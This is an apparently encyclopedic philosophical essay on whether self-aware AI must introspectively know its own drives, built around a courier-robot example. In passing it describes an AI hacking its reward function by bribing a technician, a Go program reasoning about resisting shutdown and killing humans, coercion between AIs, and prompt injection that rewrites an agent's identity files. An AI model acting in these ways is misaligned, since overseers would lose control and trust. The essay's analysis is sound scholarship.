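# Whether self-aware machines must gain introspective access to their own drives

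## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Some writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) claim that a machine that is both self-aware and generally intelligent must come to know, from the inside, the drives that cause its thoughts, and could then question or change them. People who build AI systems shape what those systems pursue, by programming or by training, but a system can pursue a goal without having any description of it. Critics of the claim reply that people are self-aware and intelligent too, yet are often wrong about why they think and act as they do. If the first group is right, such a machine could tell its makers its actual motives, but it could also discard drives that they meant it to keep.

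The claim is easier to examine as an argument in steps:

1. The machine represents itself.
2. The machine can find out the causes of things in general.
3. Its own thoughts are among those things, and its drives are among their causes.
4. Therefore the machine will gain introspective access to the drives that cause its thoughts.

The third step looks safe. Pei Wang, in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, sees no fundamental logical difference between a system's external and internal environments, since goals, actions and beliefs work the same way in both. But this defence of the third step creates a problem for the conclusion. If a machine can study its thoughts as it studies the rest of the world, it should learn about them in the same way it learns about anything else, and nothing in the first three lines makes that knowledge introspective. The conclusion also replaces "can find out" with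 "will". Most of the dispute is about whether anything can fill those two gaps.

Suppose a courier robot carries parcels around a city. During its training, a program deducted points for every route that shook the chassis, and the worn joints on the city's bridges shook it a lot. The robot now avoids bridges even when the detour adds ten minutes. When a customer asks why, it answers that bridges are unsafe. The answer is sincere, because the robot's stored description of itself contains that explanation, and it has read a lot about bridges collapsing. But its route planner ranks routes by how much shaking it predicts and takes no account of accidents. Suppose, too, that the robot can have any level of intelligence, however high.

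### Drives, self-awareness and intelligence

A drive is anything in a system that steers its thoughts and actions towards some outcomes, whether or not the system represents it as a goal. The robot's aversion to shaking counts, although the robot has no goal of avoiding shaking. Omohundro (2008) used the word more narrowly, for tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The robot's aversion is not a drive in that sense, because the robot acquired it by chance from one city's bad bridges.

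Self-awareness is having and using a representation of oneself as oneself. Chen, Faniyi and colleagues (2014), in *The Handbook of Engineering Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Systems*, distinguish five levels for computer systems. A stimulus-aware system knows of events that affect it, an interaction-aware one knows that its actions provoke reactions, and a time-aware one knows about the past or the likely future. A goal-aware system knows its current goals, preferences and constraints. A meta-self-aware system knows which of these kinds of awareness it has and can weigh their benefits against their drawbacks. The handbook makes only stimulus-awareness a prerequisite for the rest and advises engineers to leave out any capability that brings no benefit. A designer who followed it could well build a machine that has a memory and understands its neighbours but does not know its goals. Chen and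 colleagues add that a goal-aware system must know its goal in a way that lets it reason about it, so a goal merely implicit in the system's design is not enough. The courier robot is goal-aware about delivering parcels but not about shaking.

In *Animal Self-Awareness*, DeGrazia distinguishes bodily, social, introspective and narrative self-awareness, and warns against confusing having a mental state with being aware that one has it. A newborn may feel pain without being aware that it feels pain. The warning, if anything, applies more strongly to drives, since a drive need not feel like anything.

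So self-awareness does not by definition include knowledge of one's drives. If someone defined it to include that knowledge, the claim would be true by definition, and the open question would be whether any machine will ever be self-aware in that richer sense.

A machine's self-model is its representation of itself, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its contents can come from any source. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) whose identity and memory are stored in editable text files that each agent loads when it starts up. An attacker can get an agent to rewrite the file about its own character by planting instructions in what it reads. Even a true entry in a self-model may not come from self-inspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a language model (an AI system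 that produces text) that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for such systems, only because it learned to in training.

General intelligence is the ability to learn and reason well across many kinds of problems, including problems about oneself, though researchers have not settled on a definition. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter measure intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts their formula among the closest to a consensus. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides artificial general intelligence (AGI) into ten broad abilities, including mathematical ability and working memory. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts existing definitions into four families and finds none satisfactory on its own. One of these families is based on whether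 a system could learn any intellectual task that a human can learn.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises an account on which general intelligence requires neither consciousness nor sentience, and what a system can do matters more than how it does it. By that standard, a machine that answers questions about itself by reading its own records is as intelligent as one that gives the same answers by introspecting. Premise 2 can therefore be true of a machine that never introspects.

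### Looking inward and studying oneself from outside

Introspection is learning about one's own mental states by a route that depends directly on those states, not on watching one's own behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three conditions that few philosophers would drop: the process must yield judgments about mental states, only about one's own mind, and only about the present or the moment just past. Many philosophers also require the process to be direct, to detect a state that already existed instead of creating one, and to take some special effort. The effort condition matters least for machines, since a machine could monitor itself all the time.

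Inferential self-knowledge is knowledge of oneself gained the way an outsider could gain it, from behaviour, records, code or theory. People have a lot of it. For example, Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, mentions a person who discovers an implicit bias only by observing their own behaviour and, on reflection, rejects the belief that the behaviour reveals.

The courier robot could discover what drives its route choices this way in an afternoon. Its logs record every route it considered, each route's score, and its motion sensor readings. From these, the robot finds that it avoids a cobbled lane where nobody has ever had an accident and crosses a newly resurfaced bridge without hesitation. Predicted shaking, not safety, explains both choices. When the robot reruns last month's routes with the shaking estimate set to zero, the detours disappear. It now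 knows, on good evidence, that it is averse to shaking. But it learned this without introspecting, and an engineer with the same logs could have reached the same answer by the same steps.

The robot lacks privileged access, meaning a way of knowing one's own states that outside observers with the same public evidence do not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026) breaks the idea into two parts: knowledge of one's own mind is especially secure, and one gets it by a method that nobody else can use on one's behalf. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a hungry person can feel but everyone else has to infer from signs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) asks whether an AI model has access to its inner states that an observer with the same behavioural data lacks.

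Privileged access need not be perfect or complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kate, who trusts her mother but is wrong about her own attitude because she believes her therapist, who mistakenly says she does not. In *The nature and reach of privileged access*, Neta argues that people have privileged access to many facts about their own minds, but not to their unconscious states. If a machine's drives are mostly like a person's unconscious ones, even a machine with human-like privileged access would not have such access to its drives.

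The strength of the claim depends on how strictly one defines "introspective". Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, deliberately use a broad definition, which covers any process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a form it can use to control its behaviour as it goes along. This still excludes scientists who apply a theory to their own brain scans. Kammerer and Frankish observe that, with present technology, such a method would rarely help anyone control their behaviour on the spot. A robot, though, might read its logs in milliseconds and use them to control what it does. It would then arguably be introspecting in their sense, while still failing a stricter test like that of Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, who require a process more reliable than any that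 a third party could run with no more computation. A defender of the argument can make its conclusion true by choosing a loose enough definition, but the conclusion would then no longer imply that the machine has a view from the inside, which is what made it interesting.

The robot's answer to its customer is a confabulation, a sincere explanation of one's own thought or action that does not come from its real cause. A self-report is grounded if it is accurate because the state it describes helped cause the report. This is close to the "lightweight" definition of introspection in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). If the planner's estimate of the shaking had produced the words "that bridge would shake me", the robot's report would be grounded. If the robot had copied the words from a maintenance manual, the report would be just as true but not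 grounded.

### What there is to know about a drive

"It knows its drives" can mean that the machine knows what its drives are, which of them caused a particular thought, or where they came from. The courier robot, for example, could know that it has an aversion to shaking, that this aversion produced Tuesday's detour, or that the aversion came from the points it lost in training.

The robot could have some of this knowledge without the rest. If its makers tell it about the aversion and the training that produced it, the robot knows the drive and its origin from their testimony, but may still attribute Tuesday's detour to safety. It may also make the opposite mistake and attribute a detour to shaking when the real reason was a closed road. If an engineer instead connects the planner's shaking estimate to the robot's speech, the robot can accurately report that expected shaking made it avoid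 this bridge, without knowing that the same thing happens every week or why.

Of these, the origin of a drive is the hardest to know by introspection. Under the time limit in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, a person cannot know by current introspection alone what they were thinking about on yesterday's walk. The robot's training ended before its first delivery, so to learn about it the robot would need records, somebody's testimony, or a memory of the training, in which case it would be introspecting the memory. A version of the claim that includes introspective knowledge of origins therefore goes beyond what introspection, as philosophers use the word, can provide. Whether introspection reveals the causes of particular thoughts is contested. The same entry lists the bases of our decisions among the things that people are often said to learn about themselves much as they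 learn them about others.

The robot's engineers may have penalised shaking to keep the parcels safe. If so, its false answer, "safety", would be roughly right about where the drive came from, but still wrong about what made the robot turn round on Tuesday.

Roughly, a language model's drives come from training, are stored in its weights, and affect a given thought through its activations. The weights are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts, first so that the model predicts text well and then so that it gives the kind of answers its developers want. Activations are the temporary numbers that the model computes from its weights and the text in front of it. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes hypothetical AIs clever enough to understand and edit their own "mess of weights". Such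 an AI would know a great deal about itself through study, like the robot with its logs.

### How strong "must" is, and what would refute it

"Must" could mean that the claim is true by definition, so that nothing without introspective access to its drives could count as self-aware and generally intelligent. It could also mean that machines of any design will inevitably gain this access as they become more intelligent, or only that the machines people actually build are likely to gain it.

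A related debate shows why the difference matters. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system values for its own sake. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong reading, on which the combination is possible in any given environment, from a weak one, on which it is possible in at least one environment. A counterexample that depends on one special environment refutes the strong reading but not the weak one.

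A coherent description of a self-aware machine without introspective access to its own drives would refute the claim that access follows by definition, even if nobody built the machine. The courier robot seems to fit that description, so a defender of the claim has to show that the description contains a hidden contradiction. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued for a contradiction of this kind. He called a rational creature "self-blind" if it has the concepts of mental states but no introspective access to its own, and he held that no such creature is possible. Applied to every drive, the definitional claim also comes close to the doctrine that being in a mental state is enough for knowing that one is in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers now accept that doctrine for all mental states.

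The robot does not refute the claim that access is bound to come, because a defender can always reply that a more intelligent robot would gain it. A refutation would need a proof, or a well-supported theory, that some drives stay beyond introspection at every level of intelligence. Even one such drive would refute the claim that machines must gain access to all their drives, but not the claim that they must gain access to some. Lack of interest could also keep a machine from looking. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) discusses a distinction between agents that cannot reflect on their goals and agents that can but would not. A courier robot that delivers on time, for example, has little reason to start reflecting. If such machines could grow in intelligence indefinitely and never look, access would not be bound to come,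 even though every one of them could have had it.

The claim that self-aware machines are likely to gain access in practice should be tested by how often capable, self-aware systems describe their drives correctly, and whether they do so better than an outsider with the same evidence. A proof that some drive can stay hidden, or a single machine that never gains access, would be only weak evidence against the claim. If these systems mostly do no better than the outsider, even as they become more capable, the claim is false of the machines people are building, though it may still be true of machines nobody has built.

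## Why some writers expect a self-aware machine to know its drives

A machine that can find out its drives might never do so, and if it does, it might learn about them as an engineer would. Several writers have given reasons to expect more. Most of them were addressing other questions, such as how to build better programs or whether advanced AI would be dangerous, so working out what their arguments imply about drives takes some care.

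### Memory that a program can read

A program can read any part of the computer's memory that its designers let it read, including the part that holds the program itself, whereas people cannot look at their own neurons. For this reason McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that designers could usefully give programs much more self-awareness than people have (*Notes on Self-Awareness*, 2004). He wanted a theorem-proving program called SNARK to observe that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent intermediate results. One of his human examples is a person who notices that they are letting their dislike of a man bias them against his proposal. Both examples involve knowing what caused a particular train of thought, which is more than knowing what one wants.

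Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, drew a similar contrast in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). People can remember a birthday party but not how the brain stored the memory, and they cannot introspect on how they allocate attention or why one thought follows another. He listed better support for this kind of introspection among the probable advantages of non-human minds. Another was a sense for computer code, which would let a machine perceive programs that human programmers have to reason about abstractly.

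McCarthy's claim is about what designers can make readable, so it leaves open whether they will. He expected the work to be hard and thought it would need programming language features that perhaps nobody had yet conceived. If designers never did that work, their machine would not become self-aware merely because programs can read its memory.

A machine that can read its internal values may still not understand them. Suppose the courier robot can read every number in its route planner, and finds that the fourteenth term in the scoring formula has a weight of 0.83. The robot learns nothing about its motives from this until it works out that the fourteenth term predicts shaking and that the weight is large enough to send it ten minutes out of its way. McCarthy recognized this difficulty. He wrote that nobody can express what a person or robot knows about its situation in terms of basic machine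 states or neural states, and that people can observe their intentions but not the lower-level state of their brains. He proposed building hopes, fears and intentions into robots as lasting structures that the program could observe. That might work well for drives that designers put in deliberately, but the courier robot's aversion to shaking grew out of lost points and worn bridges, and nobody gave the robot a labelled structure for it.

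If an engineer connected the planner to the robot's self-model, so that the current shaking estimate appeared there under a name the robot understood, the robot would have introspective access to that drive by any reasonable definition. The access would be real though not exclusive, since an engineer who plugged into the same memory would see the same number. Readable memory is therefore a good reason to think that people could build a machine with introspective access to some of its drives, but little reason to think that a machine would acquire such access if nobody built it in.

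McCarthy also described a more modest kind of self-knowledge. In his formulas, one machine knows that it will be aware of a low battery whenever its battery is low, while another knows that it might not be, perhaps because a sensor has broken. A machine could similarly know that it might have drives it is unaware of. The courier robot would then be less quick to tell customers that bridges are unsafe.

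### What a machine would gain from knowing its motives

If knowing its drives helped an intelligent machine get what it wanted, it would have a reason to look for them. A machine that could discover its drives might then be expected to do so. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation, and that self-improving ones will clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, which assign a number to each possible outcome according to how desirable it is.

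Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk* that a system has a strong reason to understand itself before it changes its own software, because each change affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm would bring a lasting benefit, but a change that subtly altered the system's goals would also last, and the result could be terrible by the standard of its present goals. Its makers may have left those goals implicit in an algorithm, but if the system can foresee that its later versions will also modify themselves, it will want the goals stated clearly enough for those versions to keep them.

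Conflicts between goals give a machine another reason to examine its drives. A machine that plays both chess and checkers has to decide how much each matters. Omohundro also described an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, so it travels in circles, using up time and energy without improving its position. An agent that found such a loop among its own preferences could remove it. This would be a discovery about its drives, since nobody sets out to have circular preferences.

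KRAKEN, a program built by the company Cycorp, shows what a machine loses without knowledge of its own goals. It asked people questions in order to add to a large store of knowledge. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri, in *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, describe how early versions had no representation of their goals, so they could not judge whether a question served those goals, and they could not tell when their questions might be annoying the user. The developers, rather than the program, saw the need for this knowledge, and they had KRAKEN keep a formal record of the whole conversation that it could reason about.

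Omohundro's argument is about systems that supply the remedy themselves. A fair objection appears in the opening post of an online discussion, *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* The post argues that an AI with no explicit goal-directed design that just happens to make intelligent decisions has no particular reason to stabilise its goals. It suggests that people find it natural to talk about working out what they really want because they have a word for goals, and that they may be projecting this habit onto machines. One participant replied that an agent that builds its own successor has to specify the successor's goals, so it must find out what its own are. Another countered that a person can write down a composite number without writing down its factors. The reply to this was a concession that the successor's goals have to resemble the original's, but that nobody has to state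 them.

This concession weakens the argument from self-improvement a good deal. If the courier robot designs a better courier robot and copies the old route planner into it, the new robot inherits the aversion to shaking, and neither robot knows about it. Omohundro's reasoning is stronger when copying is impossible, for example when the new system describes the world in such different terms that the old scoring formula no longer makes sense. Bostrom (2012) remarks in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent whose basic concepts change might have to translate its goals into the new concepts. The agent probably couldn't do that deliberately without first finding the goals.

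Self-knowledge also uses resources. Bostrom points out that, in standard models, information that will never affect a decision has no value, and that an agent may prefer to know less if knowledge takes time or storage. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain. The courier robot differs because it already has a confabulated answer, so it sees no gap in its self-knowledge that would justify the effort of an inquiry, even though that inquiry would expose the confabulation.

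A simpler mechanism may also provide much of the benefit. Amir and colleagues distinguish explicit self-awareness, in which a system can reason about a full model of itself, from self-monitoring, which even insects and operating systems do. They describe programs with a "metacognitive loop" that detects when events differ from expectations, assesses the problem and tries a response. In one study, even a minimal loop significantly improved how well standard learning algorithms coped with a sudden change in what earned a reward. The loop needs expectations to compare with events, but not an explanation of the system's drives.

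Some machines have a reason to look for some of their drives, because knowing them is useful. The reason is strongest for a machine that rewrites itself extensively and cares a great deal about the result, and weakest for one that does its job well enough and already has a plausible account of itself. The machine doesn't have to find its drives by introspection, since a motive it discovers in its logs will help it plan just as well.

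### Reflection as part of intelligence

Some philosophers think that intelligence itself includes the ability to examine one's goals. They argue mainly against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An AI could be brilliant in that sense and have no goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have room for complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

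Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, call this instrumental intelligence and argue that a generally intelligent agent can also ask whether its task is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. Writers who warn about AI expect such a program to work out that it cannot win if someone switches it off, and perhaps that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why its thinking should stop before it reaches the thought that some things are more important than winning at Go.

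Müller and Cannon consider four objections to the conclusion that a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond any human's) would reflect on its goals and change them. Intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, might be able to but not do it, might reflect without ever revising them, or might revise them but fail to act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones, so a superintelligence should be able to as well.

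Even if they are right, the imagined Go program has an advantage over many real systems, because it knows from the start that its goal is to win at Go. It must know this before it can wonder whether winning matters. The courier robot could reflect in the same way on delivering parcels, and might decide during a flood that carrying medicine matters more than carrying shoes. It would still take the medicine the long way round to avoid the bridges. It can reflect on the goals in its self-model, but its aversion to shaking is not among them. Reflection may occasionally uncover a hidden drive, for instance when an agent notices that its choices do not fit its stated goals, but the agent must also distrust its own explanation of the mismatch.

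Engineers call a machine autonomous when it can pursue a fixed goal without human guidance, while philosophers usually mean that it can decide for itself what to pursue. In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig argues that an AI could be autonomous in the philosophers' sense, and that one with a general understanding of the world and of itself might well change its final goal as it develops. This is a claim about what is possible, and it takes the machine's understanding of itself as given. The questions at issue here are how the machine gains that understanding and whether it extends to every drive.

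In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) separates four abilities that the other arguments tend to treat as one. A system may know facts about the kind of system it is. It may also know that those facts apply to itself, as a shopper following a trail of spilled sugar may realise that the leaking bag is their own. It may introspect, and it may reflect on itself, which means looking objectively at its beliefs and values and how it came to have them, and perhaps changing them as a result. Ward holds that AI persons would need all four abilities, and that their goals might therefore change.

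Ward uses the concept of a person to connect self-awareness with the examination of one's aims. Ward would conclude that a machine that could not reflect on its values, such as the courier robot, was not a person, however intelligent it was. Ward knew of no existing evaluation of whether AI systems can reflect in this sense. It is also unclear how such a system would change its goals, and Ward asks whether reasoning in context would be enough or whether the system would have to keep learning.

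*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) argues that a superintelligent machine would find a flaw in its own motivation and repair it. The nanny is an AI that is told to maximise human happiness and decides to put everybody on a drip of the brain chemical dopamine. In the usual telling, its programmers protest that this is obviously not what they meant, and it carries on regardless. Loosemore thinks this story is incoherent, because a superintelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague at the edges, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short for lack of time. It could not know all this and also treat its conclusions as beyond question. When it found this contradiction, it would redesign itself to give weight to as much context as possible.

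Everything on Loosemore's list is a general fact about reasoning systems with limited resources, so the machine could learn it from a textbook. It needs to know how it handles its conclusions, but it does not need to perceive its drives. Loosemore expects the machine to repair itself by becoming more like a human brain. In such a system, many small elements adjust to one another, often without any clear meaning of their own, and goals depend much less on explicit statements. The machine might well behave better, but its drives would be harder to read than before. If Loosemore is right that intelligent machines will end up this way, McCarthy's readable memory will be less help to them.

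### Knowing a drive and changing it

Writers who expect machines to know their drives often expect them to change those drives as well. The replies to Müller and Cannon show why a machine could do the first without the second. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström answers their four possibilities one at a time. He argues that a machine unable to reflect on its goals would lack an ability that people have, so it would not be superintelligent. He also rejects the idea that a machine could revise its goals and then ignore them, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He accepts that a superintelligent AI would sometimes reflect on its final goals, though how often may depend on its design. But he doubts that it would revise them, except in unusual circumstances.

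His reason is that an agent needs a standard for comparing two goals. Take an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and suppose something prompts it to consider preserving ecosystems instead. It has not changed its goal yet, so it asks which choice would lead to more paperclips, and the answer is nearly always to keep the old goal.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal could never have been simply to make paperclips, but must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up. He admits that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. He does not draw the further conclusion that, until it switched, the AI might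 have sincerely but wrongly described itself as a paperclip maximiser.

Elsewhere in the paper, Häggström assumes that such an AI "knows what it wants", and contrasts it with people, whose lack of "introspective transparency" makes their goals easier to influence. He gives no separate argument for this assumption. His imagined AI uses its goal to rank options, but the courier robot's planner also uses shaking to rank options, and the robot doesn't know this. In his example of a justified change of goal, a more powerful AI learns the paperclip maker's final goal by inspecting its source code. It offers the paperclip maker a guaranteed 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and threatens to destroy it otherwise. The paperclip maker accepts because doing so will result in more paperclips.

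Dung goes further in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, arguing that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do, and might write excellent papers on ethics, without wanting to act on its conclusions. Likewise, being able to reconsider a goal does not give it a motive to change that goal. Dung answers the objection that people do change their final goals by suggesting that the fair comparison may be with basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen. People know they have these drives but still feel them, as a hunger striker still feels hungry while refusing food.

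Dung also considers an argument that moral knowledge would motivate a superintelligence to act morally. The argument assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% towards the link between judgment and motivation. But Dung argues that this link is a claim about which judgments deserve to be called moral. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, a believer in the link will say that it never made a genuine moral judgment, which Dung calls "not comforting."

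A defender of introspective access could likewise say that a machine knows a drive only if it is also able and inclined to question it. That would guarantee the connection between knowing and questioning, but only by changing what counts as knowing. A machine could still describe its drives with perfect accuracy without questioning them, but it would no longer count as knowing them.

Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to protect its final goals, however well it understands them, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still has them. He allows for exceptions. An agent might adopt a goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, delete part of a goal that takes up more memory than it is worth, or become compassionate because it already wanted to. In each case the agent changes one goal for the sake of others, and it has to know its goals fairly well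 to edit them.

Drives can also change without any such knowledge. People often let their values drift, and Bostrom suggests that this may be because they do not know precisely what those values are. He distinguishes changing one's goals from changing one's beliefs about them. When the courier robot replaces "safety" with "shaking" in its description of itself, it corrects a belief, but it will keep avoiding bridges until somebody changes the planner.

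The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent could have, so it has less to do with self-knowledge than the dispute around it suggests. Someone could accept or reject the thesis and still believe either that every superintelligence knows its drives completely or that none does.

The "Lebowski theorem", a half-joking principle usually credited to the AI researcher Joscha Bach, treats knowing a drive and changing it as a single step. *The Lebowski Theorem* states that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function", the rule that scores its behaviour. Instead of turning the solar system into paperclips, for example, the machine could bribe a technician to edit its code, or corrupt the memory that stores its score. To do this, it must find out how its reward arises and how to tamper with it, and it must want the reward itself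 more than the things the reward was meant to encourage.

Omohundro accepts that a machine could understand its own workings without wanting to change them. For example, a chess robot might keep a count of its wins in memory. A robot whose goal is to make that number as large as possible will raise it directly, while one whose goal is to win games will leave it alone because it sees that raising the number wins no games. Both robots know where the counter is, but they behave differently because their goals differ. The post also quotes a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses the pill because he understands what it would do to his motives.

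The post's author thinks the crux is whether an AI would know what its utility function "really" is. One reader doubts that it would, and expects it to end up with some goal that merely correlates with its reward. On a related point, Dung thinks that for systems trained by reward, the reward function seems to determine the final goal, at least if having a goal just means showing a certain pattern of behaviour. Ward warns that a trained agent may not adopt the reward function as its goal. If Ward is right, a machine that reads its reward function learns where its drives came from but may still be mistaken about what they are. For example, the courier robot could read the whole rule that once deducted points for shaking and reasonably conclude that it wants points, yet it still avoids bridges even though it has received no points since its training ended.

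### Working it out by investigation

A defender could give up the claim of introspective access and make a simpler one, that an intelligent machine would surely work out its drives eventually, as scientists work out other things, even if it cannot perceive them. Most of the arguments above support this claim better than the original. The machine could find evidence in its readable memory, its wish to improve would give it a motive to look, and if it is reflective, it might think of asking. Yudkowsky notes that computer programs can repeat a task endlessly without boredom and carry out long sequences of steps far faster than people can. A machine could replay its past decisions a million times, each time with a different part of itself switched off, and see which decisions changed.

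This is plausible for many drives, and the courier robot needed only an afternoon. But it is a much weaker claim, because it gives the robot no special authority about its own motives. The engineers would benefit from being able to check the robot's answer, but they could also have found that answer themselves, so its testimony would only save them work.

Investigation also depends on circumstances more than introspection would. If someone deletes the logs, the robot can no longer use them to learn about its aversion, whereas a robot that could sense its aversion would still sense it. Investigation also usually happens after the behavior in question, so examining Tuesday's detour would come too late to affect that choice. A machine that investigated itself continuously, and fast enough to steer its choices as it made them, would avoid this problem, and on a broad definition it would already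 be introspecting. But somebody would have to build it that way, or it would need a reason to build itself that way.

A drive may also bias a machine's investigation of it. A machine with an unrecognised drive to please its users might favour whichever explanation of its behaviour pleases them, and stop looking once it had found one. Outside investigators have biases too, but not necessarily that one, so they might do better than the machine with the same evidence.

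Greater intelligence does not obviously guarantee self-understanding. Yudkowsky observes that a weak AI could understand only small parts of itself, for the same reason that it could understand only small parts of any other complex system. A stronger AI could understand more, but it would probably also contain more to understand, and none of these writers shows that its understanding must catch up with its complexity. Mathematics also limits what a program can establish by reading its own code. Anyone who takes the fallback position also concedes that a rational machine could have only an outsider's methods for learning about its own mind, which Shoemaker would not have accepted.

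## Whether rationality itself requires self-knowledge

If Shoemaker was right that no rational creature can be self-blind, an intelligent machine would have some introspective access just by being rational. Nobody would need to build introspection into it or give it a reason to look inward. Some self-knowledge would then be necessary, whereas readable memory and the wish to improve make it likely at best.

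Shoemaker's target was the theory that people know their own minds through an "inner sense", a kind of perception directed inwards. Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, compare self-blindness with ordinary blindness. Blind people reason as well as anyone else and lack only a mechanism that detects certain facts about their surroundings. If self-knowledge also came from a detecting mechanism, somebody could lack that mechanism and be normal in every other way. This self-blind person could wonder whether they believed it was raining, but could find out only as a neighbour would, by watching their behaviour or studying their brain. If no such person is possible, the inner-sense theory is false.

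### The self-blind man

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining." The sentence does not contradict itself, and it is true of anyone who has not yet noticed the rain. But a person who asserts the first half implies that they believe it, and then denies this in the second half. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox.

Shoemaker used it in a thought experiment about a man named George, who is self-blind about his beliefs but otherwise normal. The steps below combine the version in Byrne and Paul's notes with the one that Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, sets out:

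1. Suppose that George is rational and intelligent and has the concept of belief, but has no introspective access to his own beliefs.
2. He can see that it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining", so he never says such things.
3. He can also see that he should give the same answer to "Do you believe that it is raining?" as to "Is it raining?"
4. He knows when it is useful to begin a statement with "I believe", for example when he has only a hunch that his keys are in the office.
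5. So nothing that George says or does gives away his lack of introspective access.
6. But if self-blind people behave exactly like everyone else, self-blindness could be the normal human condition.
7. That is absurd, so self-blindness about beliefs is impossible.

*Reasoning and Self-Knowledge* (Fricke, 2018) discusses a rule that Alex Byrne proposed for learning what you believe: if something is so, believe that you believe it. For example, George can find out whether he believes it is raining by looking at the sky. The rule almost never goes wrong, though it looks like a terrible inference because rain is hardly evidence of what George believes. To apply the rule, George has to take it to be raining, and then he believes that it is. His report about himself is therefore true even if he has mistaken a garden sprinkler for rain. If he used the same rule to work out what his friend Fred believes,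 he would often be wrong.

This seems to me the most durable part of the argument. It describes a way of knowing one's own beliefs that doesn't work for anyone else's, needs no inner sense, and takes little more than the ability to hold a thought and put "I believe that" in front of it. On a broad definition it is also introspection, because the belief itself produces the report. But Shoemaker needs to show that no rational creature could lack this ability, and George might be perfectly rational and still refuse to draw conclusions about himself from facts about the weather.

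### Whether George knows his beliefs or only sounds as if he does

One objection is that George's self-blindness would show when his evidence about the rain conflicted with his evidence about himself. In Byrne and Paul's example, a self-blind person sees the cat come in soaking wet and hears a forecast of rain, yet is going out without an umbrella, carrying important papers that rain would ruin. The cat and the forecast suggest that it is raining, but the missing umbrella suggests that this person does not believe it. George would find this very puzzling, whereas an ordinary person would not.

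Shoemaker replied that the evidence cannot conflict in this way, because the full evidence about what George believes includes his evidence about the weather. Anyone who knew that George had seen the wet cat would conclude that he believed it was raining and had perhaps lost his umbrella. Byrne and Paul answer that George cannot have the wet cat as evidence unless he believes that the cat is wet. To count having this evidence as a fact about himself, he must already know one of his own beliefs, and the thought experiment assumes he has no special way of knowing them. George could avoid this problem by using Byrne's rule to move from "the cat is wet" to "I believe that the cat is wet". He would then have a first-person way of knowing his beliefs, as Shoemaker wanted, but it would come from the rule and not from Moore's paradox.

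Kind (2003), in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, argues that Shoemaker conflates having self-knowledge with having introspective access. A self-blind person has third-person evidence about their own mind, and this evidence can explain why George avoids Moore's absurd sentence. So George may know what he believes and still be self-blind, because he didn't learn it by introspection. This is the most important reply for machines, since a machine that reads its own records could be in the same position.

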